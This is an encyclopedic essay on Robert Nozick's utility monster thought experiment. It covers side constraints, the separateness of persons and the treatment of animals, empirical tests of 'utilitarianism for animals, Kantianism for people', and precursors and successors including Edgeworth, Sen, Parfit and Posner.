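# Robert Nozick's Utility Monster in Anarchy, State, and Utopia (1974)

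## What was Nozick defending when he introduced the utility monster?

The utility monster is an imagined being that gains enormously more happiness from any sacrifice of other people than those people lose. Philosophers use this thought experiment as an objection to utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which acting rightly means producing as much happiness or well-being as possible. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the monster in two sentences of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), during a discussion of animals.

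In Anarchy, State, and Utopia, Nozick argues that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. It may not force some citizens to help others, or forbid people to do things that are bad for themselves. His case rests on individual rights, which he asserts in the book's opening sentence. Those rights would give little protection if a large enough gain in other people's happiness could always override them, so he had to address utilitarianism before he could say much about government.

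*Utility* here means a being's happiness or well-being, on the assumption that it is a quantity and that one can compare and add the quantities belonging to different beings. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of utility. Nozick pictures the calculation as a table. Each row is an available policy, each column is an individual, and each entry is the utility that the policy would bring to that individual. The utilitarian adds up every row and picks the policy with the largest sum. If uᵢ(a) stands for the utility of individual i under policy a, the rule is to choose the policy that maximizes

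U(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a).

Suppose one policy would give three people 5 units each, while another would give one of them 14 and the other two 2 each. The second policy has the higher total, 18 to 15, because one person's gain of 9 outweighs the others' losses of 3 each. *Aggregation* means adding up different people's gains and losses to reach one overall verdict, and the total doesn't show who gained and who lost.

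### Goals and side constraints

In chapter 3, Nozick approaches the structure of morality through a puzzle about the state. He imagines an "ultraminimal" state, which keeps a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay for protection. Its defender seems to contradict himself, because he cares about rights above everything yet would leave the rights of non-payers unprotected. Nozick replies that this charge depends on assuming that anyone who cares about rights must treat respect for them as a goal to maximize.

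Utilitarians treat happiness in this way, which invites a familiar counterexample. A mob enraged by a crime is about to rampage through a neighborhood, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the man would suffer less than the victims of the riot, total utilitarianism favors punishing him. Critics often attribute this to a narrow idea of the good that includes happiness but not rights. The natural fix is to count violations of rights as bad results, weighted by their gravity, and to choose the act that minimizes their total.

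Nozick calls the repaired theory a "utilitarianism of rights", but it does not protect the innocent man. A rampaging mob kills and burns, and each killing violates somebody's right. Punishing him wrongfully is a lesser violation than many wrongful deaths, so under this theory the official should still punish him.

A *side constraint* is a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than a goal to promote. Someone with a goal G and constraints C rules out every act that would violate C, then chooses whichever remaining act does most for G. A utilitarian of rights rules out nothing in advance. An official who accepts side constraints may not punish the innocent man, however many violations by the mob punishing him would prevent. The defender of the ultraminimal state is consistent in the same way, provided he thinks that forcing people to pay for others' protection violates their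 rights while failing to protect someone does not. Nozick immediately grants that this consistency does not make the position acceptable.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), rejected Nozick's conclusions about taxation but thought him wholly correct on this point. She imagines a villain who will kill five people unless you kill Charles. Killing Charles would result in four fewer violations of the right not to be killed, but she holds that you still may not kill him. If a utilitarian handles simpler cases by giving violations of rights a negative value, the case of Charles becomes a counterexample to the theory. Thomson adds that Nozick does not argue for the point and that she will not either, which is slightly unfair to Nozick, since he goes on to offer a rationale.

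### The separateness of persons

Nozick's rationale for side constraints begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. He contrasts people with tools, to which we may do anything to get a job done as long as we don't harm other people with them. If someone lends you a tool on the condition that you never use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a set amount, it is still a tool. It stops being one, and only in that respect, if no gain can override the condition. Side constraints are supposed to stop people from being tools in the same way. Nozick observes that if Kant had thought of his principle as a goal, he would have told us to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means, and we might obey that instruction by using somebody.

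This explains what the constraints express, but not yet why anyone should accept them when breaking one would do more good. People often accept some hardship for a larger benefit. They go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, they diet, and they save for old age. Why shouldn't some people bear hardships that benefit others more, for the good of society overall?

Nozick answers that society is not like the dentist's patient, who suffers the drill and later enjoys the healthy tooth. No social being makes a sacrifice and then benefits from it: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." If we impose a loss on one of them to benefit the rest, we use him, and he receives no compensating good. The *separateness of persons* is the claim that each person has only his own life, so another's gain does not compensate him for his loss.

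Nozick took the idea that persons are separate from his Harvard colleague and rival John Rawls, and an endnote to the passage cites sections 5, 6 and 30 of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Eric Mack, a philosopher who himself defends libertarian rights, presents the two arguments together in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. Rawls argues that utilitarians take a principle that is rational for one person, accepting a loss now to avoid a greater one later, and apply it to a whole society as though its members were phases of a single life. He concludes that principles for a society should reflect "the plurality of distinct persons with separate systems of ends".

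Rawls and Nozick take this shared premise in opposite directions. Rawls thinks that principles reflect the separateness of persons if everyone, each concerned with his own ends, would agree to them under suitable conditions. The principles he expects people to choose permit redistributive taxation to make the worst-off as well off as possible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains. Nozick drops the hypothetical agreement. He thinks we can recognize directly that imposing a loss on one person for the sake of others fails to respect his separate life, whether the aim is a larger total or a fairer distribution. He therefore rules out taxing a rich man to help a poor one for the same reason he rules out punishing the innocent man to calm the mob.

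Libertarians and Rawlsians can each accuse the other of misunderstanding individualism. Fried (2011), in *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, notes that libertarians attack Rawls's theory as fundamentally illiberal, while its general audience has received it as an answer to libertarians who neglect what we owe to the well-being of fellow citizens. According to Mack's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the utilitarian Peter Singer wrote in 1975 that Rawls's critique of utilitarianism leads logically to Nozick's book, and he counted this as a reason to reject the critique.

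### From the form of morality to the minimal state

Nozick needs more than a general ban on sacrifice, because his conclusion concerns what governments may do. He argues from the form of morality, which includes side constraints, to its content. He holds that the best explanation of side constraints is a strong version of the claim that individuals are distinct, each with his own life to lead, and that this claim implies a particular constraint, the libertarian prohibition on aggression against another person. Anyone who rejects the prohibition must give up side constraints altogether, explain them in a way that does not imply it, or show that one can start an attack on someone while fully accepting that he is a separate person.

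Nozick's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on a survey of rival explanations, which he does not provide. He is fairly open about the gaps, calling the argument a "promising sketch" and saying that it falls short of the full libertarian constraint. It would forbid sacrificing one person to benefit another, but it would take further steps to forbid forcing a person to do something for his own good. In a footnote he also warns that maximizing views and side-constraint views are not the only possibilities, so refuting one does not establish the other.

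In another footnote, Nozick asks whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the constraints as absolute in one place and allows the exception for catastrophe in another, but Nozick commits himself to neither reading. Leaving the question open is awkward given his own comparison with tools. If a borrowed tool is still a tool when the conditions on its use lapse for a large enough gain, then a person whose rights lapse in a large enough catastrophe is, to that extent, still available as a means.

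Thomson complained of Nozick's "wobbling" over how strict rights are. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on your back porch while you are out of town and can't be asked. She thinks we may break the box open and take the drug, but must then offer to pay at least some of the cost. That we owe you payment shows that you had a right to the drug, which the child's need overrode. On her reading, Nozick's case against redistribution works only if property rights are infinitely strict, and they plainly are not. This objection damages his politics much more than his account of moral structure. One can refuse to kill Charles to save five and still think it permissible to break into the box to save a child, because the separateness of persons does not by itself determine which rights are strict.

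### Do the constraints have a foundation?

In his 1975 review, "Libertarianism without Foundations", Thomas Nagel objected that Nozick begins from the "unargued premise" that individuals have certain inviolable rights (quoted in Natural Rights Libertarian's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, a blog post hostile to Nagel). Nozick had conceded part of this in his preface, which says that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of rights. Later in chapter 3 he looks for one. Rationality, free will and moral agency each seem insufficient to him, and he conjectures that what matters is the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan and so give it meaning. He then asks why a utilitarian could not replace happiness with meaningfulness and maximize the total, but leaves the question for another occasion.

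Mack replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the argument from separateness may give Nozick's rights as much of a foundation as Rawls gives his own theory. The comparison seems fair, but it would reassure only readers who are already satisfied with Rawls. In *Individualism and Libertarian Rights*, Mack denies that fundamental rights are self-evident and offers what he calls a partial defense of them. Nagel later came to view the constraints more favorably. Natural Rights Libertarian quotes a 1995 essay in which he explains them by the value of inviolability, and a later foreword to Nozick's book in which he calls the account of rights as side constraints one of "fundamental philosophical importance". He still did not accept unlimited property rights.

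Nozick also raised a different difficulty himself, that the constraints look irrational. If violations of rights matter so much, how can it be right to refuse to commit one when that would prevent several? Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, finds a "distinct air of paradox" in views of this kind. Hogan (2010), in *Deontology, Rationality, and Agent-Centered Restrictions*, quotes Scheffler's definition of a restriction that it is sometimes impermissible to violate even though doing so would minimize violations of that very restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. Because the definition excludes other consequences, nobody can avoid the difficulty by predicting that killing Charles would set a bad precedent.

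Mack answers that the paradox depends on two assumptions, that killing is wrong because its results are bad and that the badness of several killings adds up to something worse than the badness of one. Nozick had already rejected the second. If A were free to kill B when that was the only way to stop three murders, neither B nor anyone else would be inviolable. Christine Korsgaard reaches a related position by holding that values are intersubjective and depend on the structure of personal relations. On such a view, the wrong of a killing can lie in what the killer does to the victim, and third parties need not treat it as a quantity to minimize. Replies like these clear Nozick of inconsistency, but they will not persuade a reader who is inclined to think the number of deaths matters, since they presuppose that losses to different people do not sum.

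Utilitarians deny this, and they can do so without believing in a social super-person. Mack himself thinks Rawls and Nozick both made the argument too easy by implying that they can't. A utilitarian may hold that it is rational to reduce net burdens, whoever bears them. Going to the dentist is a special case of this principle, in which one person bears all the burdens and receives all the benefits. The utilitarian doesn't have to extend a principle about one life to society, because the general principle came first.

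Derek Parfit, in chapter 15 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), questioned the boundary between lives. On his view, a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological connections. If the unity of a life is less deep than we suppose, the divisions between lives may carry less moral weight, and adding up gains and losses across lives looks less objectionable. But the same view can also count against adding them up within a life, because if my later self is only loosely connected to me, one might doubt whether his healthy tooth compensates me for the pain of the drill.

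Alastair Norcross, in "Two Dogmas of Deontology" (2009), complains that critics of utilitarianism rarely explain their frequent charge about separateness. He divides the charge into an objection to aggregation and an objection about rights, and rejects both. Richard Yetter Chappell, in "Value Receptacles" (2015), addresses the suspicion that utilitarians see people as mere containers for happiness. He proposes a utilitarianism that treats each person's well-being as a distinct concern, valued for that person's sake. Such a utilitarian can admit that the loser in a trade-off gets nothing back, and regret the loss for the loser's sake, while still judging that the larger gain to others justifies it.

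That is probably the best utilitarian position on the question, and it shifts the dispute to whether gains to one person can ever justify an uncompensated loss to another. Mack points out that to answer no, Rawls and Nozick need to hold that a cost is rational for me to accept because it spares *me* a greater one. Costs and benefits should then be weighed only within a life, unless someone gives a further argument for weighing them across lives. Mack also recognizes that this would not be enough for Nozick. If no one can weigh my loss against your gain, then your gain is no reason to impose the loss on me. But it does not follow that imposing it wrongs me, and Nozick's side constraint requires that it does. Mack finds material in Nozick that suggests how to close this gap, but no compelling argument.

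Separateness also cannot explain by itself why Charles's claim prevails over those of the villain's five hostages. It explains why he would have a complaint if we killed him, but each hostage also has only one life and will get nothing in return for losing it. Nozick therefore had good reason not to rely on the abstract argument alone, and to look for cases such as the utility monster, in which the larger sum of utility seems to justify nothing.

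## What does the passage say, and what is it doing in a discussion of animals?

The utility monster appears on page 41, near the end of the section "Constraints and Animals". Nozick has argued that side constraints protect people. He then turns to animals, which most of us think have few such protections or none, hoping the comparison will show what the constraints involve.

Nozick begins with a case meant to show that animals count for something. Suppose you feel like snapping your fingers to some music, and you know that through a strange causal connection the snap will kill 10,000 contented, unowned cows. He asks whether it would be perfectly all right to snap your fingers anyway, even if the cows died painlessly. The wrong can't be damage to a farmer's property, because nobody owns the cows, and killing them isn't a mercy, because they are contented.

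Some moralists, including Kant, have objected to cruelty to animals because they think it makes people more likely to harm other people. Nozick asks why, if it were acceptable to do anything to an animal, someone who kept the difference between animals and people in mind would become dangerous to people. He also asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around.

Nozick next considers eating meat. He believes that people in the United States could eat as healthily and cheaply without it, so what they gain from eating animals is some extra pleasure. He then imagines that he enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place to swing it is where a cow is standing, so the swing would smash the cow's head. He would take no pleasure in hurting the cow, and he could exercise by touching his toes instead, but that would be less fun. He asks what principle would allow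 killing a cow for the extra pleasure of eating it but forbid killing one for the extra pleasure of the swing. Nozick concludes that Americans should not eat animals. He admits that the comparison can't force anyone to agree, since a reader who finds no such principle might decide that swinging the bat is acceptable too.

Nozick also considers the defense that farm animals benefit from our eating them, because otherwise they would never have existed. By the same reasoning, a couple who had reached a legal limit on children could have one more on the understanding that they would kill it at age three. He replies that once the child exists, it has claims even against the people who created it in order to violate those claims, and that animals may have such claims too, though perhaps weaker ones.

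### A slogan for animals and people

Nozick then states a position that he labels "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It requires us to maximize the total happiness of all living beings, subject to stringent side constraints on how we treat humans. Under this position, we may sacrifice an animal for people or other animals if the benefit exceeds the loss to the animal, but we may not sacrifice a person for other people or for animals.

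Nozick calls this position "too minimal" before he states it. He also calls the part about animals "negative utilitarianism", a term philosophers normally use for the view that reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness. Nozick instead means that the first clause forbids sacrifices that don't produce a greater benefit but doesn't require the ones that do. A negative utilitarian in his sense may spare a cow even when killing it would increase total happiness.

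The slogan has some appeal for a Kantian who thinks that utilitarianism neglects the limits on how we may treat people. There could well be beings between persons and stones that lack those strict protections but are not mere objects. Utilitarianism assumes that happiness is all that matters and that individuals are interchangeable. Nozick suggests on the Kantian's behalf that these assumptions are false of persons but might be true of animals.

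Nozick's table of policies and individuals belongs to a separate argument for utilitarians. Each column stands for an organism of any species and counts once. If cows are capable of less happiness and suffering than people, the numbers in their columns will usually be lower, but a utilitarian cannot consistently leave those columns out. Ignoring faint experiences would not exclude animals either, because an animal burning alive suffers more than a mildly annoyed person. Nozick notes that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham counted animals' happiness in this way but thought we could eat them, reasoning that they do not dread death for long beforehand and that slaughter hurts less than a natural death.

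In this table, one being matters more than another only if its numbers are larger. If cows matter less than people because they can feel less, then a being that could feel vastly more than people would matter more than people do.

### The two sentences

Just before introducing such a being, Nozick asks whether the slogan protects people too strictly. He suggests that the constraint might be relaxed a little, so that we could inflict slight discomfort on a person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. But a thoroughgoing utilitarian, who weighs the suffering of animals and people together, would let us make a person suffer whenever this prevented slightly greater suffering in an animal. Nozick finds that principle unacceptable even when the suffering prevented is another person's.

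Nozick next introduces the monster as an extreme case of the same permissiveness. "Utilitarian theory is embarrassed by the possibility of utility monsters", he writes, meaning beings that get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others" than the victims lose. Feeding everyone to the monster would increase total utility, so utilitarianism "seems to require that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick considers unacceptable.

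Nozick gives no figures, but a small example shows how the calculation works. Three people and a monster each start with 10 units of utility. If we sacrifice the three people, they drop to 0 and the monster rises to 100.

| Policy | Person A | Person B | Person C | Monster | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Sacrifice the three people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

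The people lose 30 units between them and the monster gains 90, so total utilitarianism favors the sacrifice. Maximizing average utility favors it too, because the average rises from 10 to 25 if we count the dead at 0, and to 100 if we count only the survivor. Nozick says a few lines later that maximizing average utility would allow someone to kill everybody else if that made him ecstatic.

The word "any" in Nozick's definition is important. Suppose the monster gains 30 units from each victim. As we sacrifice the three people one at a time, the total rises from 40 to 60, then to 80 and 100, so the utilitarian never has a reason to stop. If the monster gained less from each successive victim, utilitarianism might require only one or two deaths. The conclusion that we should *all* be sacrificed follows only if the monster gains more from every death, including the last, than the victim loses.

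The definition concerns gains and losses, so a monster needn't start out happier than everyone else. It needn't be wicked either. Nozick gives it a "maw", which recalls the pages on eating animals, but he doesn't describe it attacking anyone. In his example, the wrongdoers are the utilitarians who sacrifice people to it.

His wording is also more cautious than the vivid image suggests. He refers to the "possibility" of utility monsters and does not claim that any exist. The possibility is enough for his purpose if utilitarianism is supposed to be true of every possible case, but a utilitarian who offers it only as guidance for the actual world could ask why he should be embarrassed. Nozick also writes that the theory "seems to require" the sacrifice, which leaves room for a reply. When he adds "unacceptably", he is making a judgment that he expects readers to share, and he gives no further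 argument for it here.

### People as utility devourers

The next sentence, which begins "Similarly", applies the example to the slogan. If people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining far more from the sacrifice of an animal than the animal loses, then "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" would require or allow us to sacrifice animals almost every time. Nozick suggests that we may feel this makes animals "too subordinate to persons". He writes "requiring (or allowing)" because a full utilitarian would have to make these sacrifices, whereas a negative utilitarian, in Nozick's special sense, would only be permitted to.

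So the monster is partly meant to help the reader see a cow's position. We object to being sacrificed because another being would gain more utility from our deaths than we would lose. Under the slogan, side constraints protect people from being sacrificed on these grounds but don't protect animals, and we could be the beings that gain from their deaths.

A Kantian can resist the comparison. He may think it unacceptable to sacrifice people to the monster precisely because they are persons, in which case his reaction is no evidence about cows. This is a serious gap if Nozick means the comparison as a proof, but he claims less than that when he writes "we may feel". His sentence is also conditional. Given what he has just concluded about meat, Nozick evidently doesn't think that Americans gain enough from eating animals to count as utility devourers. He objects that the slogan would offer animals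 no protection if they did.

Nozick then asks whether a utilitarian could object to killing people painlessly in the night without warning, or to killing someone and immediately creating an equally happy replacement, which would leave total happiness unchanged. If the utilitarian says that murder is wrong because it frightens potential victims, he must explain what they are afraid of. Nozick expects that the utilitarian will need a supplementary theory for such cases, and that it may become the main one.

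This prepares for the conclusion that utilitarianism is inadequate even for animals. Nozick is much less sure what should replace it. He asks whether respect for an animal's life matters in addition to its experiences, whether it would be wrong to breed contented natural slaves, and whether we did that when we domesticated animals. He admits that this "thicket of questions daunts us".

The experience machine, the book's other famous thought experiment, comes next and continues the argument. Nozick asks whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. If you wouldn't, something matters to you besides how your life feels from the inside. He says that until we know what that is and that it doesn't apply to animals, we cannot reasonably claim that only their felt experiences limit what we may do to them.

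### Beings above us

If some beings rank below people, others could rank above them. Nozick therefore describes a scale with three kinds of moral status:

- **Status 1:** no one may sacrifice or harm the being for the sake of any other organism.
- **Status 2:** others may sacrifice it, but only for beings higher on the scale.
- **Status 3:** others may sacrifice it for beings at its own level or higher.

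We usually put ourselves at the top and animals at the bottom, which leaves open what has status 2, the rank in between. Nozick suggests, "Perhaps we occupy status 2!" It would then be wrong to use people for the benefit of other people, but permissible to use them for the benefit of something greater.

Nozick imagines meeting beings from another planet whose children pass through every stage of moral development known to our psychologists. The beings say they then go through fourteen more stages, which we are too primitive to understand. They claim that their mature moral understanding lets them see that they are permitted to sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. Nozick does not ask us to believe them, since later stages of development may be worse than earlier ones. Senility, he points out, is not made desirable by the fact that one must go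 through all the other stages first. But the story raises the possibility that the beings are right and we can't tell.

Nozick concludes that absolute side constraints and a hierarchy with humans in the middle account equally well for all our moral judgments about cases people have actually faced, so those judgments don't settle which theory is right. As long as humans never meet or affect anything higher on the scale, a person with status 2 has the same protection as a person with status 1. Both theories forbid killing one patient to save five, and both allow us to treat animals differently. They differ only about superior beings, which had no part in shaping our views.

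The superior beings' claim rests on their rank, while a utility monster's claim rests on the size of its gain. A monster could have no more moral understanding than a crocodile. If we have status 2, nobody may sacrifice us to a monster at or below our level, however much it would gain. The superior beings might be entitled to sacrifice us for a far smaller benefit than the monster's. Even if the hierarchy also requires that they gain more than we lose, as Nozick's first description of it suggests, rank still determines who may benefit. A utilitarian would ignore rank and compare the gains with the losses.

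In a footnote, Nozick explains why it is hard to turn the middle status, status 2, into a quantity to maximize. Suppose we give every human life infinite worth relative to other human lives. Killing one person to benefit another would then produce neither a net gain nor a net loss, so a theory that only forbids lowering the total would allow a killing that status 2 forbids.

This makes the reaction against the monster harder to interpret. Someone who refuses to sacrifice people to it may accept absolute side constraints, or may assume that its moral status is no higher than ours. To find out which, we would have to ask whether they would still refuse if the monster's moral status were higher than ours.

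### Later tests of the slogan

Many philosophers have taken the slogan to express common sense about animals. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, tested this in ten studies with 4,662 participants. In the first, 905 Americans read that a virus would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed ten healthy ones to find a vaccine. The individuals were humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs, with one species assigned at random to each participant. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

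The average was 2.85 for humans and between 4.33 and 4.85 for the animals, with pigs highest. Sixty-five percent thought it was never right to kill the ten humans, however many others this would save, compared with 25 percent for pigs. People were clearly more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but they had more reservations than the slogan implies.

A smaller study of 142 people varied the victims and the beneficiaries separately:

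| Sacrifice | Participants who called it right |
|---|---|
| 10 humans to save 100 pigs | 4.2% |
| 10 humans to save 100 humans | 51.4% |
| 10 pigs to save 100 pigs | 80.3% |
| 10 pigs to save 100 humans | 85.9% |

The slogan fits the answers about pigs fairly well, but it fits the answers about humans less well because about half the participants were willing to kill ten people to save a hundred.

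Caviola and colleagues call the slogan a "good first approximation" but think the results fit a view they name "multilevel weighted deontology" better. On this view, constraints protect both humans and animals, and they weaken as moral status falls. A rating below 7 for animals is not very strong evidence of a constraint by itself, because participants in another study gave an average of only 5.83 to destroying ten chairs or paintings to save a hundred. The better evidence is that the average in the same study fell to 4.70 for animals and 3.28 for humans. Participants also placed animals between humans and objects when asked how easily one individual could replace another, which is close to Nozick's suggestion that animals are intermediate beings.

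Differences in the capacity to suffer do not fully explain the pattern. Participants were more willing to sacrifice puppies, described as extremely sensitive to pain, than human patients in a vegetative state who could feel nothing. When the researchers invented an extraterrestrial species, participants gave it more protection if it could reason and plan, but its ability to feel pleasure and pain made no detectable difference. Caviola and colleagues suspect that the way they described suffering partly explains the second result. Still, neither result is what we would expect if people judged these cases by adding up utility.

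We can learn from such surveys whether people agree with the slogan, but not whether it is correct. Medical research is a better test of that, because experimenters may severely harm an animal for benefits that are individually small. An experiment might put a monkey through weeks of agony to produce a cream that spares many millions of people a few minutes of itching each. With enough users, the total benefit would exceed the monkey's loss, and the slogan would permit the experiment. Anyone who would still refuse to do it accepts at least one side constraint on the treatment of animals. If a defender of the slogan replies that the monkey's suffering is worse than we imagine, we can add more people with itches to the example.

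Sebo (2022), in *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans?*, keeps a moderate version of the slogan as practical guidance. He objects that hybrid theories lack a common value for settling conflicts, such as whether to kill one person or 10,000 dogs. This is a little unfair to Nozick's formulation, which settles that case by forbidding the sacrifice of a person for animals. But the formulation does not explain why no number of dogs could justify the sacrifice.

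Sebo proposes accepting one moral theory for all sentient beings and deriving different rules from it for different groups. A utilitarian has reason to adopt something like side constraints in everyday life, because people who calculate case by case make biased and sometimes disastrous mistakes. A believer in rights may allow harm to a few when the stakes for others are high enough, as they often are in decisions that affect whole populations. There are about eight billion humans and quintillions of other animals, and their needs constantly conflict, so we cannot deal with every insect as an individual. Sebo therefore recommends relatively Kantian duties to humans, relatively utilitarian duties to insects, and a mixture for many animals in between. *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian*, an essay on the ethics website Reducing Suffering, similarly argues that many of the benefits of following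 strict moral rules arise only in human society.

Sebo rejects the idea that human interests matter more simply because they are human, and his version would be much kinder to animals than Nozick's. But a utilitarian who adopts it still faces the problem of the utility monster. Sebo treats side constraints as habits for people who calculate badly, and he allows exceptions when there is very good reason to think that breaking a constraint would do much more good than harm, as there would be with a monster whose gains were certain.

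## How did two sentences become a standard objection?

Nozick gave the utility monster two sentences and then returned to his argument about animals. Derek Parfit, who later became the example's best-known critic, had commented on the whole manuscript. The name was new, but the problem was almost a century old: should a utilitarian give more resources to a being that gets more happiness than others from the same amount?

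### Edgeworth accepts unequal shares

Utilitarians have a simple argument for equality. A poor man gains more happiness from an extra pound than a rich man does, so moving money from rich to poor increases total happiness until their incomes are equal. The argument assumes that people are alike in how much happiness they get from money. The legal scholar Richard Posner explains in *Utilitarianism, Economics and Legal Theory* (1979) that Bentham and many other utilitarians thought we should assume this when we have no information about how people differ.

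The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth gave up the assumption in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He wanted to make utilitarianism an exact science. Near the start of the book, he imagines someone distributing a fixed quantity of fuel among engines that differ in efficiency, with the aim of getting as much energy as possible. He asks whether the more efficient engines should get more fuel. Edgeworth thought that a utilitarian distributing wealth faces much the same problem.

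Edgeworth had already published his solution in an 1879 article, *The Hedonical Calculus*, which he reprinted in the book with slight changes. In his definition, one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if the first gets more pleasure from any given amount of wealth, and also more additional pleasure from any given increase in wealth. The second condition concerns *marginal utility*, the extra utility a being gets from one more unit of a resource. Edgeworth assumes that everyone's marginal utility falls as they get richer.

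He then hands out the wealth in small portions. Everyone starts with just enough to reach the zero point of happiness. The first portion beyond that goes to someone with the highest capacity. The second goes to another person with the highest capacity, because the first person would now gain less from it. Eventually everyone in this group is so well supplied that a further portion would produce more pleasure in the group below, whose members then start to receive something too. If yᵢ is person i's wealth and uᵢ(yᵢ) the utility he gets from it, the process ends when

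uᵢ′(yᵢ) = uⱼ′(yⱼ)

for any two people i and j who have received more than the minimum. Their marginal utilities are then equal, so moving a little wealth from one to the other would not increase the total. People with equal capacities end up with equal wealth. Otherwise, Edgeworth concludes, "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure". The last three words are an addition of 1881; the article had promised the more capable only more means.

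Edgeworth was not embarrassed by this, and thought it gave a utilitarian basis to a sentiment he found in many good men, in favor of "the privilege of man above brute, of civilised above savage", and the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He repeatedly called the differences in capacity "supposed", but he drew practical conclusions from them. He preferred plural votes, based partly on capacity for happiness, to universal equal suffrage. His calculations about population implied that people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it none, though he expected the rule to be less strict in practice. He also allowed that the happiness of some of the lower classes might be "sacrificed to that of the higher classes".

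However, Edgeworth thought it improbable that the best distribution would push the least capable far below the minimum, because "excessive physical privations cannot be counterbalanced by any superfluity of refined pleasures". He thought that in a famine, leaving aside the interests of later generations, even people of unequal capacity should get equal shares. This limit fails for Nozick's monster, whose gain outweighs even the loss of a life. Edgeworth based the limit on his beliefs about human pleasure and pain, so it doesn't answer an objection that uses a merely possible creature.

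### Sen's pleasure-wizard

The economist Amartya Sen used people's unequal capacities for utility as an objection to utilitarianism in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), a year before Nozick's book appeared. He gave the better-known statement of it in a Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* (1979), where he asks how a utilitarian would divide a fixed income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income.

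Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide. The disabled person's utility is the square root of his income, and the wizard's is twice the square root of hers. The figures are illustrative, but they fit Sen's description, and marginal utility falls for both people.

| Division | Disabled person's income | Wizard's income | Disabled person's utility | Wizard's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
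| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Highest total utility | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |

With equal incomes, the disabled person already has half the wizard's utility. The utilitarian then takes away more than half his income because the wizard gets more utility from it. Sen calls the disabled person "doubly worse off".

Sen acknowledged that the example doesn't imply that utilitarians must always shortchange disabled people. A person can have less utility than others at a given income and still gain more from extra income, for instance if it would buy him a wheelchair, so a utilitarian would give him more. The objection applies when someone is at a disadvantage in both total and marginal utility.

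A utilitarian might respond by rescaling the numbers, so that an extra unit of income for the disabled person counts as a larger gain. Sen replies that utility would then express a moral judgment about who should benefit, rather than describe how much each person benefits, so nobody could use it to justify that judgment. The reply seems logically right to me, but one could still keep the descriptive numbers and give some of them extra weight, though that would no longer be utilitarianism.

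The argument also does not require that the worse-off person always come first. Sen's 1973 book included the Weak Equity Axiom, under which someone who would be worse off than another person at every equal income must not receive the smaller income. By 1979 he accepted that this was stronger than he needed. Anyone who gives some weight to a person's overall disadvantage has already departed from utilitarianism, which counts only how much each extra unit would add.

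The economist John Harsanyi defended the utilitarian division as the fair one. In a passage that Sen quotes, he says that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people whose needs are equally urgent. Harsanyi's claim is plausible if the urgency of a need is the utility that meeting it would produce, but Sen disputes that assumption. Sen grants that utilitarians will favor equality when everyone gets the same utility from the same income. He calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the utilitarian aims for equal marginal utilities and reaches equal totals by accident.

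Sen's example is much less dramatic than Nozick's. Nobody dies, and the wizard gets only twice as much out of a given income as the other person. This makes his example harder to dismiss as fantasy, since people differ in this way. It is also easier for a utilitarian to accept, because an unequal division of income is less shocking than a massacre.

### The monster after 1974

Parfit brought the monster into population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Reasons and Persons*, he discusses what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Total utilitarianism implies this because enough small amounts of happiness add up to more than any fixed sum. Parfit describes the large population as another utility monster. Its total happiness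 is greater because it contains so many people, whereas Nozick's monster is a single being whose extraordinary life Parfit doubted we can really imagine.

In legal theory, Posner accuses utilitarianism of "moral monstrousness" in a 1979 article, which is a different idea from Nozick's monster. He means both its readiness to sacrifice an innocent person to a social need and its refusal to rank pleasures morally. To illustrate the second, he imagines that A spends his leisure pulling the wings off flies while B feeds pigeons, and that A enjoys himself more because he has a greater capacity for pleasure. If we leave aside the flies' suffering, which Posner expects would be slight, a consistent utilitarian must judge A the better man.

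Posner repeated the charge in *The Economics of Justice*, and *an ethical theory for the marketplace*, a 1982 review in The Harvard Crimson, passed it on to student readers. In the book, his "utility monster" is a sadist with an enormous capacity for pleasure. Posner was recommending a rival theory, wealth maximization, which counts a pleasure only to the extent that someone is able and willing to pay for it. Under that theory, the sadist would have to buy his victims' consent, which Posner expects would "soon deplete the wealth of all but the wealthiest sadists".

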